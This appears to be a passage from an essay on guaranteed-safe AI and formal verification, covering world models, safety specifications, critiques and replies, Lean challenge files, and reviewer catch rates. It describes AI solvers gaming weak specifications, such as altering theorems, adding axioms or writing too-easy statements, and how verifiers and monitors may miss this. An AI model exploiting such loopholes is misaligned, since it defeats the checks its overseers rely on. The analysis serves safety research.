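Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to provide quantitative guarantees for AI systems in safety-critical uses, instead of relying on tests alone. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with a proof or with a bound on the probability of failure.

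The guarantee is therefore only as good as the model and the specification. For errors in the model, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the bound is about 96.5 per cent for an hour and 99.94 per cent for a minute. This is one reason to verify a system for short periods and renew the approval, an option they also discuss.

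This formula gives the probability of satisfying the specification as written, so it has no term for a wrong specification. Dalrymple and colleagues list the gap between what people specify and what they intend among the central reasons to worry about advanced AI. People often replace a concept that is hard to define, such as harm, with something easier to measure. The substitute may match the concept in normal situations but fail once a system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be "highly accurate", especially for a system that is good at optimising or planning. If they are right, e will tend to rise as solvers improve.

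Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that developers could combine several specifications, or use AI systems to criticise a draft and find cases where two drafts disagree. Developers could also write conservative specifications, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety and so reject some harmless behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to relieve the pressure to optimise further. Being completely satisfiable doesn't make a specification adequate, since the empty list satisfied its specification completely.

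The proposal also includes monitoring the system in use for signs that the world model is inaccurate. In the cooled-sensor example, a good model would predict both the normal reading and the hot room. Observations would match these predictions, so the monitor would raise no alarm. Somebody would also have to monitor the outcome that matters, which again requires knowing what the specification left out.

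Dalrymple and colleagues expect reuse to reduce the work that specifications require, because developers can check new systems against existing specifications. Reuse also gives more people a chance to find a mistake in a specification. Until someone does, however, every system that relies on it may have the same loophole, so a single oversight can lead to many escapes.

### Disagreement about formal guarantees

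Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also helped write that proposal, had made a stronger claim a year earlier in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They imagine hardware that would not run a program without a proof that the program complies with agreed rules.

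People would still be responsible for the specifications, and AI would help make them complete. Tegmark and Omohundro start with simpler requirements and leave ones such as not driving humanity extinct for later. They call it "quite easy" to specify formally that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. That specification is easy to write, but a system could meet it perfectly and still let in an intruder with a stolen password, because the stolen password is a valid credential.

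Under their plan, secure hardware would enforce the rules, and any change to them would have to follow other rules, such as a voting procedure. This protects good rules from attackers but could also make a bad one slower to fix.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that formal verification can provide guarantees in the near term against the threats that matter most. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world, that the most serious threats are too complex to model, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. He also expects AI to help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications.

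One of Dickson's examples is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that the program was free of certain internal faults, but not that the landing would succeed. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20 per cent of the failure risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

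Most of Dickson's argument is about the gap between a model and the world, but one example is about the gap between a specification and its intent. A chatbot's developer might want a proof that it never spreads misinformation. A specification that only forbids false content would miss a genuine photograph presented out of context, which can still mislead people.

Several people replied that Dickson had attacked a more extreme position than the one in the 2024 proposal. Martinez Suñe pointed out that the proposal does not require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions, because he expects both more powerful adversaries and AI systems that are much better at mathematics.

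Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, gives the fullest reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that a model never matches the world exactly but argues that it can still be sound if it errs on the side of caution. Dickson had written that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body for years. Ammann replies that you can guarantee a virus cannot infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies.

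Such a conservative rule lowers both e and h. But someone still has to choose which harm the rule covers. Dickson also mentions harmful DNA inserted directly into human cells, which a rule about viral entry doesn't address.

Ammann responds to the gap between specification and intent by proposing to formalise only which states of a particular system are acceptable, rather than everything people value. In one design, an advanced controller has a simpler backup. The verifier checks a couple of steps ahead that the backup could still recover, and the system switches to it before recovery becomes impossible. The verifier doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller is always safe, so the requirement on that controller is easier to state, but the designers still have to define a safe state for the backup.

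She adds that an explicit specification lets outsiders look for mistakes, but that this alone does not close the gap. She considers the approach suitable for electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots.

One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, called it "risible" to claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. The critic welcomed monitoring but thought a real guarantee would make it pointless. That goes too far, because the guarantee depends on a model that may be wrong. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to build verified software but does not accept it as a substitute for AI safety work.

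In May 2026 the British research agency ARIA published a new plan for its programme in this field, which Ammann directs. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people audit specifications, for example by showing them edge cases and counterexamples. It no longer focuses on winning international agreement to run powerful AI only behind a verifier, because Ammann thinks timely agreement is less likely than before. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where much of the system is software and the modelling problem is smaller.

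Neither side has measured how often such specifications would be wrong. Both expect specifications to remain hard to write when proofs become easy to produce, so a reliable verifier does not settle their disagreement.

### Fixed statements and trusted authors

Lean users have proposed standards for the narrower problem of deciding whether someone has really proved a famous conjecture. Rute recommends challenge files, in which a trusted person states the theorem in Lean with a placeholder for the proof. Anyone who claims a proof must prove exactly that statement. Two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, compare the submission with the challenge file. In December 2025 Rute described both tools as at best in beta.

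He also wants challenge files to avoid code from outside Mathlib, so that the target is clear. At the time, *Formal Conjectures* relied on more than 4,000 lines of its own supporting code. Myers asked for a standard way to check that proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms. In July 2025 the company Harmonic had published Olympiad proofs with `native_decide`, a command that relies on compiled code and has been used to prove contradictions. Kim Morrison had to review each use by hand and concluded that they were fine.

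These standards would block some escapes and leave others untouched:

| What goes wrong | Challenge file and separate checker | Main statement written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Solver changes the theorem or adds an assumption | Should block it | No protection by itself |
| Solver adds an axiom or conceals a placeholder | Should block it | No protection |
| Solver redefines a term in the statement | Should block it | No protection by itself |
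| Model mistranslates the problem | No protection | Prevents it |
| Person misstates the problem | No protection | No protection |

A challenge file mostly blocks tampering, so it would not have stopped the empty list. Rute acknowledges that a challenge file can itself be wrong, and Boris Alexeev, replying to him, calls such misformalisation the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

A model that developers reward for provable statements may learn to write statements that are too easy. Having a person write them removes that danger, because a mathematician's mistakes have no particular tendency to help the solver. But people still make mistakes, as the AI audits of the statements by Browning and colleagues showed. Having a person write the statement and a model audit it is probably safer than relying on either alone.

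The standards also work best where scrutiny is already greatest. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow distinguishes well-known conjectures such as the Riemann hypothesis, for which many people can check a single challenge file, from ordinary lemmas in a preprint. For a lemma, an average referee would have to confirm that the Lean version matches the text, which Chow considers very hard even when the author cooperates. He suggests setting that problem aside for now.

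### Settings in which the problem is minor and settings in which it is not

There is a good case for calling the problem minor when solvers usually succeed and other people soon depend on the result. Examples are an intermediate lemma in a collaborative project and a small function for which the user already has correct test answers. Reviewers don't need to be very good in these cases. Human annotators recognised 63 per cent of the certified weak specifications in Dafny-Synthesis. That figure concerns loopholes, but if reviewers caught exploits at the same rate, with h = 0.30 and e = 0.02, about 2.4 per cent of the solutions that passed would be unintended. The harm from each escape could be about 40 times the benefit of a good solution before the losses outweighed the gains. A wrong lemma that wastes somebody's afternoon is well below that limit.

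This case can still hold when the stakes are large. A power company could limit the damage with a backup controller and compare a new controller's results with the old one's before relying on the new one. These measures lower k even if no one finds every loophole.

The opposite case is strongest for a powerful solver working on a task that it can rarely do as intended, with a specification that no later proof will test and a result that acts directly on the world. Security software also has opponents who search for loopholes. None of the studies described so far documents an accident caused by a verified controller with a wrong specification, so this case rests on likely harm rather than recorded harm. It is still hard to dismiss because the required catch rate is so high. With h = 0.001 and e = 0.02, reviewers would have to catch 99.95 per cent of exploits to keep the unintended share at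 1 per cent. By the rule of 3/n, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a check is this good would require testing it on about 6,000 independent, realistic errors without a miss, whereas Sun and colleagues planted 240 in their test of Clover.
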